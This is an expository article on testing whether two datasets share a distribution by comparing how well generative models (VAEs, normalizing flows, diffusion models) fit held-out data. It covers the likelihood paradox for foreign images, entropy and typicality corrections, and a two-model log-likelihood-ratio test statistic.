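# Testing whether two datasets share a distribution by how well generative models fit them

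## What does it mean for two datasets to share a distribution?

A machine-learning model learns from a training set of examples, and its developers judge it on a separate test set. They usually treat the test score as a forecast of how the model will do on new data. This assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the new data all come from one source, in the same proportions. Few people check this assumption, and when it is false, machine-learning systems "tend to fail silently", as Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) write in *Failing Loudly*. The assumption can be false even for a standard benchmark. In *The SVHN Dataset Is Deceptive for Probabilistic Generative Models*, Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023) found that the official training and test sets of SVHN, a popular collection of house-number photographs, do not seem to come from the same distribution.

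A two-sample test is a statistical test of whether two sets of observations came from the same distribution. Such tests are old and well understood when each observation is a single number, but the choice of test is much less settled for images, which consist of thousands of numbers. One approach uses generative models, such as image generators, which are fitted to data to represent its distribution. If two datasets share a distribution, a generative model should fit held-out data (observations not used in the fitting) from both equally well, apart from chance variation. A gap in fit too large to be explained by chance is evidence that the distributions differ.

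### Distributions, samples and tests

Suppose a company trains a vision system on photographs from car cameras and evaluates it on photographs from a later month. Consider only whether each photograph shows night or day. A *distribution* gives the probability of every possible outcome, so here one number is enough to specify it. If the probability of night is 30%, the probability of day is 70%. A *sample* is a finite set of observations from a distribution. The observations are *independent* if knowing some of them does not help to predict the rest. A hundred consecutive frames from one drive would be far from independent, since a dark frame usually follows a dark frame. Statisticians write "i.i.d." for observations that are independent and share a distribution.

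An image's average brightness varies continuously, unlike whether it shows night or day, so any exact brightness has probability zero. A *density* describes such a quantity with a curve whose area over a range equals the probability of that range. The curve's height is not a probability and can exceed 1. A whole image also has a density, over a space with one dimension for each value in the image.

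The company doesn't know either distribution; it has only the two datasets. It takes 100 photographs from each and finds 30 night scenes in the training sample and 45 in the test sample. The *null hypothesis* is that the two distributions are identical and the 15-point gap is due to chance. The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a gap at least as extreme as the one observed. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.03. For statistics without a convenient formula, one can get a p-value by reshuffling the dataset labels many times. If the company decided beforehand to reject the null hypothesis at any p-value up to 0.05, it rejects it here. The p-value is not the probability that the distributions are the same, which also depends on how plausible a difference was to begin with.

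The *false-alarm rate* of such a rule is how often it rejects when the distributions are the same, and its *power* is how often it rejects when they differ. *Two-Sample Testing via Path-based Inference* (English, Lai and colleagues, 2026) states both requirements formally. It requires the false-alarm rate to stay under a chosen limit whatever the shared distribution is, but defines power only against a particular pair of differing distributions. Power also depends on sample size. If the true shares of night scenes are 30% and 45%, the company's rule rejects about 20% of the time with 25 photographs from each dataset, about 59% with 100, and about 99% with 400.

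### How two datasets can differ

Most datasets for training classifiers hold pairs: an input x, such as a photograph, and a label y, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". One can split the joint distribution of the pairs in two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

Here p(y | x) is the distribution of labels for a given input, and p(x | y) is the distribution of inputs for a given label. Kinds of shift are usually named according to which factor changes and which stays the same.

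In *covariate shift*, the inputs change while the relationship between inputs and labels, p(y | x), stays fixed. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In *label shift*, the label frequencies change while p(x | y) stays fixed, for example when more of the photographs contain pedestrians but the pedestrians look the same as before. In *concept shift*, p(y | x) changes. The same photograph might get a different label because the annotators have started to count cyclists as pedestrians. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) notes that this can happen wherever a class is defined relative to some frame of reference.

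A test that uses only images compares p(x) in the two datasets. Pure concept shift does not change p(x), so no such test can detect it, however many images it has. Label shift normally does change p(x), because the distribution of images is a mixture of the distributions for each label, weighted by label frequency. An image-only test may therefore detect label shift, but it cannot distinguish it from covariate shift. According to *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023), almost all real shifts are an unknown mixture of concept, label and covariate shift.

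Two datasets can also differ because the second contains new kinds of data, or because it contains the old kinds in new proportions. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of ten datasets with realistic shifts, models both cases by treating the data as coming from several domains, such as hospitals or cameras, each with its own distribution P_d. The training and test distributions are mixtures of the same P_d with different weights. If every test domain had weight zero in training, the test data are new in kind. This is the case for the tumour images in *WILDS*, where the test images come from a hospital not used in training, and for its wildlife photographs, where they come from different camera traps. If all the test domains appeared in training and only the weights changed, *WILDS* calls it subpopulation shift. The boundary is blurry, since a test domain may have been present in training but very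 rare.

Benchmarks use the term "subpopulation shift" in conflicting ways, so it is safer to describe the shift in plain words. *BREEDS* (2020) uses the term for subpopulations that a model has *not* seen in training, which is nearly the reverse of the *WILDS* usage. A change in proportions is still a difference in distribution, even if every test image, taken individually, could plausibly belong to the training set.

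### Measuring fit: likelihood, entropy and divergence

The *log-likelihood* of an observation is the logarithm of the probability, or the density, that a model assigns to it. Logarithms are convenient because the probabilities of independent observations multiply, so their logarithms add. The negative base-2 logarithm is measured in bits, so an outcome with probability 1/8 corresponds to 3 bits. A better model assigns the data fewer bits on average.

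The car photographs show what goes into that average. With the correct probabilities for the training set, 30% and 70%, the night-or-day feature costs 0.881 bits per photograph. This is the *entropy* of the distribution, the lowest average cost that any model can reach. Someone who used the test set's probabilities instead, 45% and 55%, would pay 0.949 bits for the same photographs. The extra 0.068 bits is the *KL divergence* (short for Kullback–Leibler). For a distribution P and a model or second distribution Q,

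KL(P‖Q) = average, over x from P, of log [p(x) / q(x)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Its value depends on their order. Describing the test photographs with the training probabilities takes 0.072 extra bits, while the reverse takes 0.068. Adding the two gives the *Jeffreys divergence*, here 0.140 bits, which is the same in either order.

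The average negative log-likelihood of data from P under a model Q equals the entropy of P plus KL(P‖Q). *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses this identity to explain why people train models by maximizing likelihood. The entropy of the data does not depend on the model, so maximizing likelihood is the same as minimizing the KL divergence. But two datasets can have different entropies, so when we compare them, a low negative log-likelihood can mean that the model fits well or merely that the data have low entropy.

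KL divergence also splits into terms that correspond to the kinds of shift. The divergence between two joint distributions equals the divergence between the inputs plus the average divergence between the labels given the inputs. It also equals the divergence between the labels plus the average divergence between the inputs given the labels. In *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022) estimate these terms and test each against its own null hypothesis. The split also shows that the divergence between the inputs is a lower bound on the total divergence, but not an upper bound.

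### Bits per dimension

Researchers usually report the fit of an image model in *bits per dimension* (BPD), which is the negative log-likelihood in bits divided by the number of values in the image. A lower BPD means a better fit. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes the divisor as the number of pixels. This is right for greyscale images, but a colour pixel holds three values, so a 32 by 32 colour image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values.

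Digital images store each value as one of 256 levels, while many models define a density over continuous numbers. The usual fix is to add a little random noise to each value, which fills the gaps between levels, and then rescale. On a scale from 0 to 1, each level has a width of 1/256, so the density is 256 times the probability of the level, and the BPD comes out 8 too low. *Distillation of a tractable model from the VQ-VAE* (2025) therefore adds 8 to the BPD. *StAD* (Jagwani, Thorp and colleagues, 2026) scales its images from −1 to 1, where each level is twice as wide, and adds 7. After the correction, a model that treats all 256 levels as equally likely scores exactly 8 BPD.

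A diffusion model that Jagwani and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, averaged about 3.40 BPD on 2,048 test images. That is about 10,450 bits per image, compared with 24,576 for the raw values. Even a gap of 0.1 BPD adds up to about 307 bits over an image's 3,072 values. An image that takes 307 fewer bits has a density 2^307 times as high, a factor with 93 digits. But the scores had a standard deviation of 0.58 BPD across images, nearly six times that gap, so one image would be almost no evidence of a 0.1 BPD difference between datasets, though the average over a couple of thousand could easily show it.

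### Three families of generative model

A *variational autoencoder* (VAE) learns to generate data from a short hidden code. One network, the decoder, turns a code into a distribution over images. The probability of an image is the average of the probabilities the decoder gives it over all possible codes, and nobody can compute that average exactly for a useful network. So a second network, the encoder, learns to estimate which codes could have produced a given image. Together, the two networks give a lower bound on the log-likelihood, called the evidence lower bound or ELBO. The ELBO falls short of the true log-likelihood by the KL divergence between the encoder's distribution over codes and the correct one for that image. This shortfall may be larger on one dataset than on another, so a difference in their ELBOs can come from the encoder rather than the density.

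A *normalizing flow* learns an invertible transformation that turns images into simple random noise, typically Gaussian. Running it backwards turns noise into images. Because the transformation loses nothing, the density of an image follows from a formula:

log p(x) = log p_noise(f(x)) + log |det ∂f(x)/∂x|

The first term is the log-density of the transformed image under the noise distribution, and the second corrects for how much the transformation f stretches or squeezes space around x. The likelihood is exact, but every layer must be invertible and have a determinant that is easy to compute. For years, this requirement limited how well flows worked on images. *Normalizing Flows with Iterative Denoising* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a revival of flows built on the Transformer, the network design behind language models. These flows learn from images with added Gaussian noise,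 so their exact likelihoods are for noisy images.

A *diffusion model* learns to remove noise. In training, a network is given an image with a random amount of noise added and estimates the original image, or equivalently the noise. To generate an image, one starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Lai and colleagues class the likelihoods of diffusion models, like those of VAEs, as bounds or approximations, and those of flows as exact. That holds for the usual diffusion model, in which the steps are random. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) showed that the same network also defines a deterministic path from image to noise, the solution of an ordinary differential equation, along which one can compute a likelihood much as with a flow. *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models* (2021) points out that one trained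 network therefore gives two probabilistic models, each with its own likelihood. Because the network is always imperfect, the two likelihoods can differ. The computation needed for the exact calculation also grows as the square of the number of values, so most people use a faster random estimate. Anyone comparing two datasets this way has to use the same procedure for both.

Here, an "exact" density is exact for the model. A normalizing flow, for example, computes its own density without error, but that density may still describe the data poorly.

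### When a test finds no difference

A p-value above the threshold does not show that the two datasets match. With 25 photographs from each dataset, the company's test would miss a 15-point gap in the share of night scenes about four times in five, so failing to find a difference would be very weak evidence that there is none.

More data does not always help a test detect a difference. A test that compares only the share of night scenes cannot detect that the later month was rainier if rain is equally common by day and by night. Rabanser and colleagues make the same point about tests that first compress images to a few numbers. Many different images compress to the same numbers, so the images can change while the numbers do not. The check that Xiao and colleagues ran on SVHN has this limit too, and they describe passing it as necessary but not sufficient for matching distributions.

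A non-rejection is evidence against differences that the test would probably have detected. With 400 photographs from each dataset, it is strong evidence against a gap as wide as 30% versus 45%. It is almost no evidence against a gap of 30% versus 32%, because the test would detect such a gap only about 9% of the time, not much above its 5% false-alarm rate.

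## Can one model's likelihood show that a second dataset differs?

The simplest check fits one generative model m to part of dataset A, then compares its average loss (average negative log-likelihood) on the rest of A with its average loss on dataset B. A clear gap in either direction is evidence that the datasets differ, however good or bad the model is. But very different datasets can have the same average loss, and the model can even fit B better than the data it was trained on.

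### The loss gap

Let p be the distribution of A and q the distribution of B. The average loss on each dataset is the entropy H of its distribution plus the KL divergence between that distribution and the model. Subtracting the loss on A from the loss on B gives

gap = [H(q) + KL(q‖m)] − [H(p) + KL(p‖m)]

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem, 2021) uses this split to explain why likelihoods mislead. If the model is perfect, KL(p‖m) is zero and KL(q‖m) measures how far B is from A. But the gap also contains H(q) − H(p), which depends only on how varied each dataset is.

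As a one-dimensional example, suppose that A follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that m matches it exactly. The loss at a point x is ½ log(2π) + x²/2, in nats (units of the natural logarithm, about 1.44 bits each), so the average loss on a dataset depends only on the dataset's average x². For A, the average x² is 1 and the average loss is 1.419 nats.

If B has mean 0 and variance 0.25, its average loss is 1.044 nats, which is 0.375 nats lower than A's. B's loss is lower because its entropy is 0.693 nats below A's, which more than offsets the KL divergence of 0.318 nats. If B instead has mean 0.6 and variance 0.64, the average of x² is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, the same as for A, so their average losses are equal. The KL divergence of 0.223 nats exactly cancels the drop in entropy, and more data would not reveal a difference in average loss.

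In images, such effects add up over thousands of values. Suppose an image has 3,072 independent values, each with variance 1 in A and 0.25 in B. The average gap in loss is then 1,152 nats per image, while the standard deviation of the loss across A images is only about 39. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that when the gap is this large compared with the spread, the reversal affects nearly every image, not just the average. Their bound implies that a random B image in this example has a higher likelihood than a random A image more than 99.8% of the time.

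### High likelihoods for foreign images

Researchers saw this problem in practice before they could explain it. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalizing flow, on two standard datasets and evaluated it on others. CIFAR-10 shows animals and vehicles, and SVHN shows house numbers. FashionMNIST has small greyscale pictures of clothing, and MNIST has handwritten digits. The losses are in bits per dimension (BPD).

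| Training dataset | Its training images | Its test images | Foreign test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | SVHN: 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | MNIST: 1.833 |

The CIFAR-10 model's BPD was 1.075 lower on SVHN's house numbers than on new CIFAR-10 images, a difference of about 3,300 bits per image. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods was shifted toward higher values, so a few outliers did not cause the gap. The gap lasted throughout training, and averaging the likelihoods of five models did not remove it. It also appeared in a VAE and in PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. But a Glow trained on SVHN did not assign higher likelihoods to CIFAR-10 images than to SVHN images. Under the CIFAR-10 model, images of a single flat colour had the highest likelihood, at 0.589 BPD.

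The Glow trained on SVHN gives a lower bound on the difference between SVHN and the CIFAR-10 model. It scored 2.057 BPD on the SVHN test images. No model can average less than the entropy of the data, so the entropy of those images is at most 2.057 BPD. The CIFAR-10 model scored 2.389 BPD on the same images, so the KL divergence between them and that model is at least 2.389 − 2.057 = 0.332 BPD, or about 1,000 bits per image. The entropy limit holds for any model, so the bound is valid despite the mismatch that Xiao and colleagues found between SVHN's own training and test sets. The KL divergence was large, but the house numbers had such low entropy that the CIFAR-10 model still gave them higher likelihoods, on average, than CIFAR-10 images.

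Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the reversal to variance. The two datasets have roughly the same average image, but SVHN's pixel variance is 11% to 21% lower, depending on the colour channel. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, much as the narrow normal distribution sits inside the wide one. Their derivation is a local approximation and covers only flows that stretch space equally for every image, but it correctly predicted that moving pixel values towards mid-grey, which shrinks the variance, would raise the likelihood.

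### Typical sets and the group test

One explanation is that a foreign image can have a high density and still lie far outside the *typical set*, the region where samples actually fall. For example, in a normal distribution over images centred on a flat grey image, the grey image has the highest density, but samples almost never look like it. With 3,072 values per image, nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations from the centre (the square root of 3,072), because there is far more volume at that distance than near the centre. According to *Machine Learning* (2025), a review, flows can give foreign data the higher likelihood when the data fall outside the typical set in this way along directions where the training data vary little, since those directions dominate the likelihood.

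Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned this into a test for a batch of M images. The test asks whether the batch's loss is unusual, whether high or low:

statistic = | average loss on the batch − average loss on the training set |

The training average estimates the model's entropy. The threshold is the 99th percentile of the statistic over many batches of size M, drawn with replacement from held-out images of the training distribution. Using held-out images keeps the usual small rise in loss on new images from counting as a difference.

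With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected 42% of batches of two SVHN images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. An ordinary t-test on the average losses did about as well, at 44% and 100%. So most of the improvement seems to come from pooling images and checking for likelihoods that are unusually high as well as unusually low, rather than from the theory of typical sets.

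The test also failed badly in some cases. With Glow trained on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the CIFAR-10 losses peaked at nearly the same value as the CelebA losses. As a whole, the CIFAR-10 images were even closer to the training average than CelebA's own test images. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test rejected only 1% of batches of 25 images from NotMNIST, a collection of letters. A test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares images pairwise, rejected all of them, so the images contained information about the difference that the average loss did not capture. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test rejected only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes.

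Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that the test accounts for the entropy of A but not of B, so a lower entropy in B can still cancel a large KL divergence. The normal distribution with mean 0.6 is an example.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, object to using the typical set to define what is foreign. In a long sequence of coin flips with a 75% chance of heads, the all-heads sequence is the most probable one, but it is not in the typical set. Replacing one particular sequence with 75% heads by the all-heads sequence would give a set that is just as small and slightly more probable. They see no good reason to call the all-heads sequence foreign and the other one not. This objection seems right for judging a single image, but it matters less for comparing datasets, because there the average loss only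 needs to behave the same way when the distributions are the same, not define what is foreign.

### Correcting for complexity

Another group of repairs tries to remove the entropy term. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, compared each image's likelihood with its file size after standard image compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 across a dozen datasets. They also averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks, and the likelihood rose as the images became simpler.

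Their score subtracts the compressed size, in bits per dimension, from the loss. They judged it by the AUROC, the probability that a random image from the other dataset gets a higher score than a random image from the training dataset. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the correction raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The score did much worse on datasets similar to CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.736 on CIFAR-100. With PixelCNN++, a later version of PixelCNN, the AUROC on CIFAR-100 was only 0.535, and the correction lowered the AUROC on TinyImageNet from 0.642 to 0.589.

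Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, replaced the compressor with a second neural network, a background model trained on copies of the training data with typically 10% to 20% of the values replaced at random. This corruption destroys the objects but keeps general features such as the amount of black background, so dividing one likelihood by the other should cancel those features. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.095 to 0.931. On DNA from bacteria, where the raw likelihood mostly followed the share of the letters G and C, it rose from 0.626 to 0.755. The method needs tuning, and for the SVHN experiment they chose the settings using greyscale CIFAR-10 images as stand-in foreign data.

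Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show why ratios can work. If r is the background model, then over data from q

average of log [m(x) / r(x)] = KL(q‖r) − KL(q‖m)

The entropy of B has cancelled out, but the answer now depends on r, and a poor choice of r leaves the original problem in place. In the one-dimensional example, let r be a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 4. The log-ratio is log 2 − 3x²/8, which again depends on the data only through x². On average, the narrow B still scores higher than A, and the B with mean 0.6 still scores the same as A. As Zhang and colleagues note, a ratio is the best possible statistic when r correctly describes the foreign data, but it loses power against other alternatives. Someone who already has dataset B can avoid guessing r by fitting the second model to B.

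### Model error and the choice of coordinates

Zhang and colleagues blame the models. They consider it reasonable to assume that the true CIFAR-10 distribution would never produce a house number. Under that assumption, a perfect model would give house numbers a density of zero, so a high density must be an error. Such an error can have little effect on the loss. Suppose that A consists of a million equally likely images and B of 10,000 others. A model that moves just 1% of its probability from A to B gives each B image a slightly higher probability than each A image, yet its loss on A rises only from 13.8155 to 13.8255 nats. Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ to give low likelihoods to a chosen foreign dataset and found that its likelihoods on its own data could stay high. This shows that there are better solutions that ordinary training does not find.

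The weak point in Zhang and colleagues' argument is the assumption that the datasets do not overlap at all, which they themselves call untestable. Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even the slightest Gaussian noise on the images gives every possible image a positive density. The normal distributions above also show that a perfect model can produce the reversal, but the two explanations are compatible. Low entropy reduces the loss on SVHN, and model error may keep KL(q‖m) from being large enough to offset this. It is hard to say how much each contributes, because nobody can measure the entropy of natural images directly.

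Le Lan and Dinh make the more basic objection that a density depends on the coordinates used to represent the data. An invertible change of coordinates, as in a normalizing flow, lowers the density wherever it stretches space, although the data are the same. They prove that a suitable change can rank the points by density in almost any order.

The loss gap becomes zero for every possible B if we replace each x in the one-dimensional example with the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The data in A are then uniform between 0 and 1, with a density of 1 everywhere, so the loss is zero at every point. For the narrow B, the KL divergence is still 0.318 nats, because the stretching factors cancel in the ratio q/m. But B's entropy is now −0.318 nats, so the two sum to zero and the typicality test fails in these coordinates too.

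Zhang and colleagues answer that a point with zero density keeps zero density in any coordinates, but this again works only if the datasets do not overlap. Although people rarely choose coordinates to defeat a test, they inherit them from cameras and file formats. A model of brightness and a model of its logarithm can give different likelihood gaps for the same photographs.

### Diffusion models and newer flows

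Better image models have not removed the problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) reports that complexity also strongly affects the likelihoods of diffusion models, through the contributions from low-noise steps. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) steered diffusion models towards the images with the highest likelihood and got blurry pictures and cartoon-like drawings, although the training data contained no cartoons. Blurring an image raised its likelihood, and on a dataset of faces the model's likelihood estimates had a 97% correlation with the amount of information in the image, measured by file size. *Devil is in the Details* (2025) finds that ordinary samples with higher density also tend to have less detail. So if the car company's later photographs were slightly out of focus,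 a model of the earlier ones would probably fit them better.

Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, changed the entropy directly by adding Gaussian noise to SVHN's images of house numbers. They scored the images with Glow trained on CIFAR-10. The AUROC was very low at first but approached 1 once the noise had a standard deviation above about 0.01. As noise is added, the average loss on SVHN goes from below that on CIFAR-10 to above it, so the two must be equal at some noise level. At that level, comparing averages would show no difference between the noisy SVHN images and the CIFAR-10 photographs.

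Their repair uses a separate pretrained network to measure how much each image looks like the training data, and adds more noise to images that look less like it. A variant that discards the image and gives the flow only the noise worked about as well. They conclude that the order of the likelihoods depends mostly on entropy rather than image content. The variant's success also means that the separate network, rather than the flow, detects which images differ from the training data.

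In *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025) trained a diffusion model on the internal features of an image classifier instead of on pixels. With CIFAR-10 as the training data and CIFAR-100 as the foreign data, the likelihood reached an AUROC of 0.869, compared with 0.582 for the raw pixel likelihoods of Serrà and colleagues' Glow. With the datasets swapped, it reached 0.731. This suggests that much of the trouble comes from computing likelihoods on pixels. But Järve and colleagues prove that low density is the best possible signal only under an assumption such as foreign data being spread uniformly over the space, and whether that holds depends on the features.

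*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticises the earlier repairs for reducing a model to one or a few numbers. Its method works on batches and uses a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds its density from many simple sums and products. It keeps the likelihoods from all the circuit's nodes, which may reveal a difference even if the final likelihood is unchanged.

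### From single images to whole datasets

Most of this research is about detecting whether a single image is foreign, which is harder than detecting whether two datasets differ. Zhang and colleagues prove that every test of a single image does no better than chance against some foreign distributions, even with perfect knowledge of A. If two datasets differ only in their proportions of each kind of image, there may be no foreign images to find.

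The reversed sign matters much less for comparing datasets than for flagging individual images. With an AUROC of 0.083, flagging images with low likelihood works very badly, but the likelihoods still separate the two datasets very well, in the unexpected direction. A comparison that counts gaps in both directions can detect this difference.

Cancellation can still occur here. Suppose the share of night scenes rises from 30% to 45% and nothing else changes. The gap is then 0.15 times the difference between the average losses on night and day scenes. If night scenes average 3.0 BPD and day scenes 3.6, the later photographs' average loss is 0.09 BPD lower. If the two averages are equal, the gap is zero however many photographs the company collects.

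Model error and the choice of coordinates also affect this check, but less severely. They change which differences it can detect, but they do not create a gap between matching datasets, provided that the images from A are held out. In the table above, Glow's loss was 0.078 BPD higher on CIFAR-10's test images than on its training images, so comparing against training images could easily produce a false alarm. A worse model can even detect a difference better. Zhang and colleagues treated one trained Glow as the true distribution and briefly trained another on its samples. The second model distinguished celebrity faces from those samples slightly better than the true density did, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

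A test can also compare the whole distribution of losses, not just the average. In 2019 experiments by Nalisnick and colleagues with Glow trained on ImageNet, a test of this kind rejected 89% of batches of 25 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 74% for the typicality test. With enough samples, such a test would also detect the normal distribution with mean 0.6, whose losses are slightly less spread out than those of A.

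But some differences between datasets do not change the losses at all. Zhang and colleagues take points (x₁, x₂) from a two-dimensional normal distribution centred on zero, with equal variances and no correlation. They flip the sign of x₂ wherever the two coordinates have opposite signs. This empties half of the plane, but every point stays the same distance from the centre, so its density under the original distribution is unchanged. No test that uses only the losses can detect this difference, even with a perfect model and unlimited data.

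## How do models fitted to both datasets give a test?

A model fitted only to A can miss a difference between the datasets because its loss on B depends on both how varied B is and how badly the model fits it. Fitting a second model to B lets us separate these two effects. We compute each held-out point's log-likelihood under both models and subtract one from the other, which cancels the datasets' entropies.

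### The two-model statistic

Split each dataset into a training part and a held-out part. Fit a density p̂ to the training part of A and a density q̂ to the training part of B. Then give every held-out point x, from either dataset, the score

s(x) = log p̂(x) − log q̂(x)

The score is positive if A's model gives x the higher density. The test statistic is the difference between the two groups' average scores:

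T = (average s over held-out A) − (average s over held-out B)

Suppose first that both models are exact. The average of log [p(x)/q(x)] over A is KL(p‖q), and over B it is −KL(q‖p). Subtracting the second from the first gives KL(p‖q) + KL(q‖p), the Jeffreys divergence. Using both directions avoids an arbitrary choice between them. *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison* (2011) points out that a test based on the KL divergence can give different results depending on the direction.

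*Comparing Generative Models with the New Physics Learning Machine* (2025) includes a log-likelihood-ratio test with exact densities among the tests it compares. In practice, people almost never know both densities, so they have to use fitted models. The average of log p̂ over A is then −H(p) − KL(p‖p̂), and the average of log q̂ over A is −H(p) − KL(p‖q̂). The entropy H(p) appears in both and cancels, and H(q) cancels in the same way on B. With many held-out points, T approaches

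[KL(p‖q̂) − KL(p‖p̂)] + [KL(q‖p̂) − KL(q‖q̂)]

In *Statistical Inference for Generative Model Comparison*, Gao, Sun and Su (2026) use the same cancellation to decide which of two generative models is closer to one set of test data. They prove that, among the f-divergences (a family of measures based on the ratio of two densities), only the KL divergence allows this cancellation.

The score also doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. An invertible change of coordinates adds the same stretching term to both log-densities at each point, so the term cancels in their difference. Le Lan and Dinh's objection to comparing raw densities therefore doesn't apply to this score.

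As an example, let A and B be normal distributions with variance 1 and means 0 and 0.5. With exact densities, the score is s(x) = 0.125 − 0.5x. It averages 0.125 over A and −0.125 over B, so T is 0.25 nats, and its standard deviation is 0.5 in both datasets. With 100 held-out points from each, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the difference about 94% of the time. The one-model check, with an exact model of A, has a gap of only 0.125 nats and noisier losses, so it would detect the difference about 20% of the time. It would need ten times as many held-out points to match the two-model test.

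The two-model statistic can also detect differences that leave a single model's losses unchanged. In Zhang and colleagues' sign-flipping example, the two coordinates of the altered points have a correlation of about 0.64. Even a two-dimensional normal distribution fitted to B would capture this correlation, and T would be about 0.68 nats.

### What estimation error does

As with the one-model check, bad models can reduce power but do not by themselves cause false alarms. The function s is fixed after training, so T has mean zero if the held-out points share a distribution. This holds even if the "log-likelihoods" are only bounds, as with a VAE.

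In the one-dimensional example, suppose the fitted means are 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 0 and 0.5. T then averages 0.15 nats instead of 0.25, so it underestimates the Jeffreys divergence. The score is still a straight line in x, but with a different slope. A permutation test compares T with the values it takes when the same scores are reshuffled, so the change of slope does not affect the result.

Estimation errors do more harm when the data have many dimensions. Suppose each point has 100 independent coordinates with variance 1, and the two distributions differ only in the mean of the first coordinate, by 0.5. We estimate all 100 means in each dataset from 100 training points. T still averages 0.25 nats, but the errors in the other 99 coordinates add noise to every score, raising the scores' standard deviation from 0.5 to about 1.5. With 100 held-out points from each dataset, the power falls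 from 94% to roughly 22%. Restoring it to 94% would take about nine times as many held-out points.

Scoring the training points would be much worse. In the 100-coordinate example, T would then average about 2.25 nats, nine times the true divergence. It would average 2 nats even if the datasets shared a distribution, because each model would have fitted the noise in its own sample.

English and colleagues, whose test uses learned denoisers instead of densities, similarly prove that it keeps some power despite estimation error, as long as each model fits its own dataset better than the other model does. This condition is much weaker than requiring the models to be accurate.

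They also measured how much imperfect models weaken the test, using two-dimensional data made of three clusters, with a tenth of B's points altered. They first used the exact distributions and then mixtures of normal distributions fitted to 500 points per dataset. When the altered points formed a new cluster, the test rejected in all ten runs with the exact distributions and in nine with the fitted ones. When they formed a stretched copy of an existing cluster, the number of rejections fell from seven to four, because the fitted mixture did not always have a separate component for the altered points.

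Since T is a difference between average scores, the individual scores also show which points contribute most to it. With the fitted mixtures, an altered point from the new cluster scored as more typical of B than an unaltered point 98% of the time. For the stretched cluster, this happened 83% of the time, because the altered points near its centre look like unaltered ones.

This does not make T a reliable estimate of how far apart two image datasets are. Gao and colleagues cite a result that, in d dimensions, the error of the best possible estimate of a KL divergence can shrink as slowly as n^(−2/d), where n is the sample size. At that rate, halving the error in 20 dimensions would take about 1,000 times as much data. A test requires less, since it only has to distinguish T from zero.

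### Comparing the fitted densities directly

The idea of testing with two fitted densities is older than neural generative models. In 1994, the statisticians Anderson, Hall and Titterington proposed a test based on kernel density estimates. A kernel density estimate puts a small bump, such as a narrow normal curve, on every observation and averages the bumps. Their statistic is the integrated squared difference between the estimates for the two datasets:

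∫ (p̂(x) − q̂(x))² dx

Multiplying out the square gives averages of pairwise similarities within A, within B and between the two. If both estimates use the same normal bumps, the result is exactly a squared MMD whose kernel is a normal curve √2 times as wide as the bumps. So this test is a precursor of both the kernel tests and the tests with fitted models.

English, Fukumizu and Suzuki (2026), in *Two-Sample Testing via Generative Processes*, propose a related test that also needs no training. For every pair of one A point and one B point, they move the A point part of the way towards the B point and add noise. This gives one smooth density, and moving the B points towards the A points in the same way gives another. If the datasets share a distribution, so do the two sets of moved points.

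Their statistic is the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*, the average of the KL divergences from each of the two densities to their equal mixture. The test can use every observation because none has to be set aside for training. On one of the harder versions of an MNIST benchmark, with 200 images per dataset, their test had a power of 77%, against 62% for the best competing test. They warn that power may fall in higher dimensions, as it does for other tests of this kind.

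Neural networks can replace the bumps. In *Distance assessment and analysis of high-dimensional samples using variational autoencoders*, Inacio, Izbicki and Gyires-Tóth (2020) train one VAE on each dataset. They draw a random code for each VAE, compute the KL divergences in both directions between the two decoders' outputs, and average the result over many draws.

This average is easy to compute, but up to a constant factor it is only an upper bound on the Jeffreys divergence between the two fitted models. It stays above zero even when the models are identical, because two random codes usually give different images.

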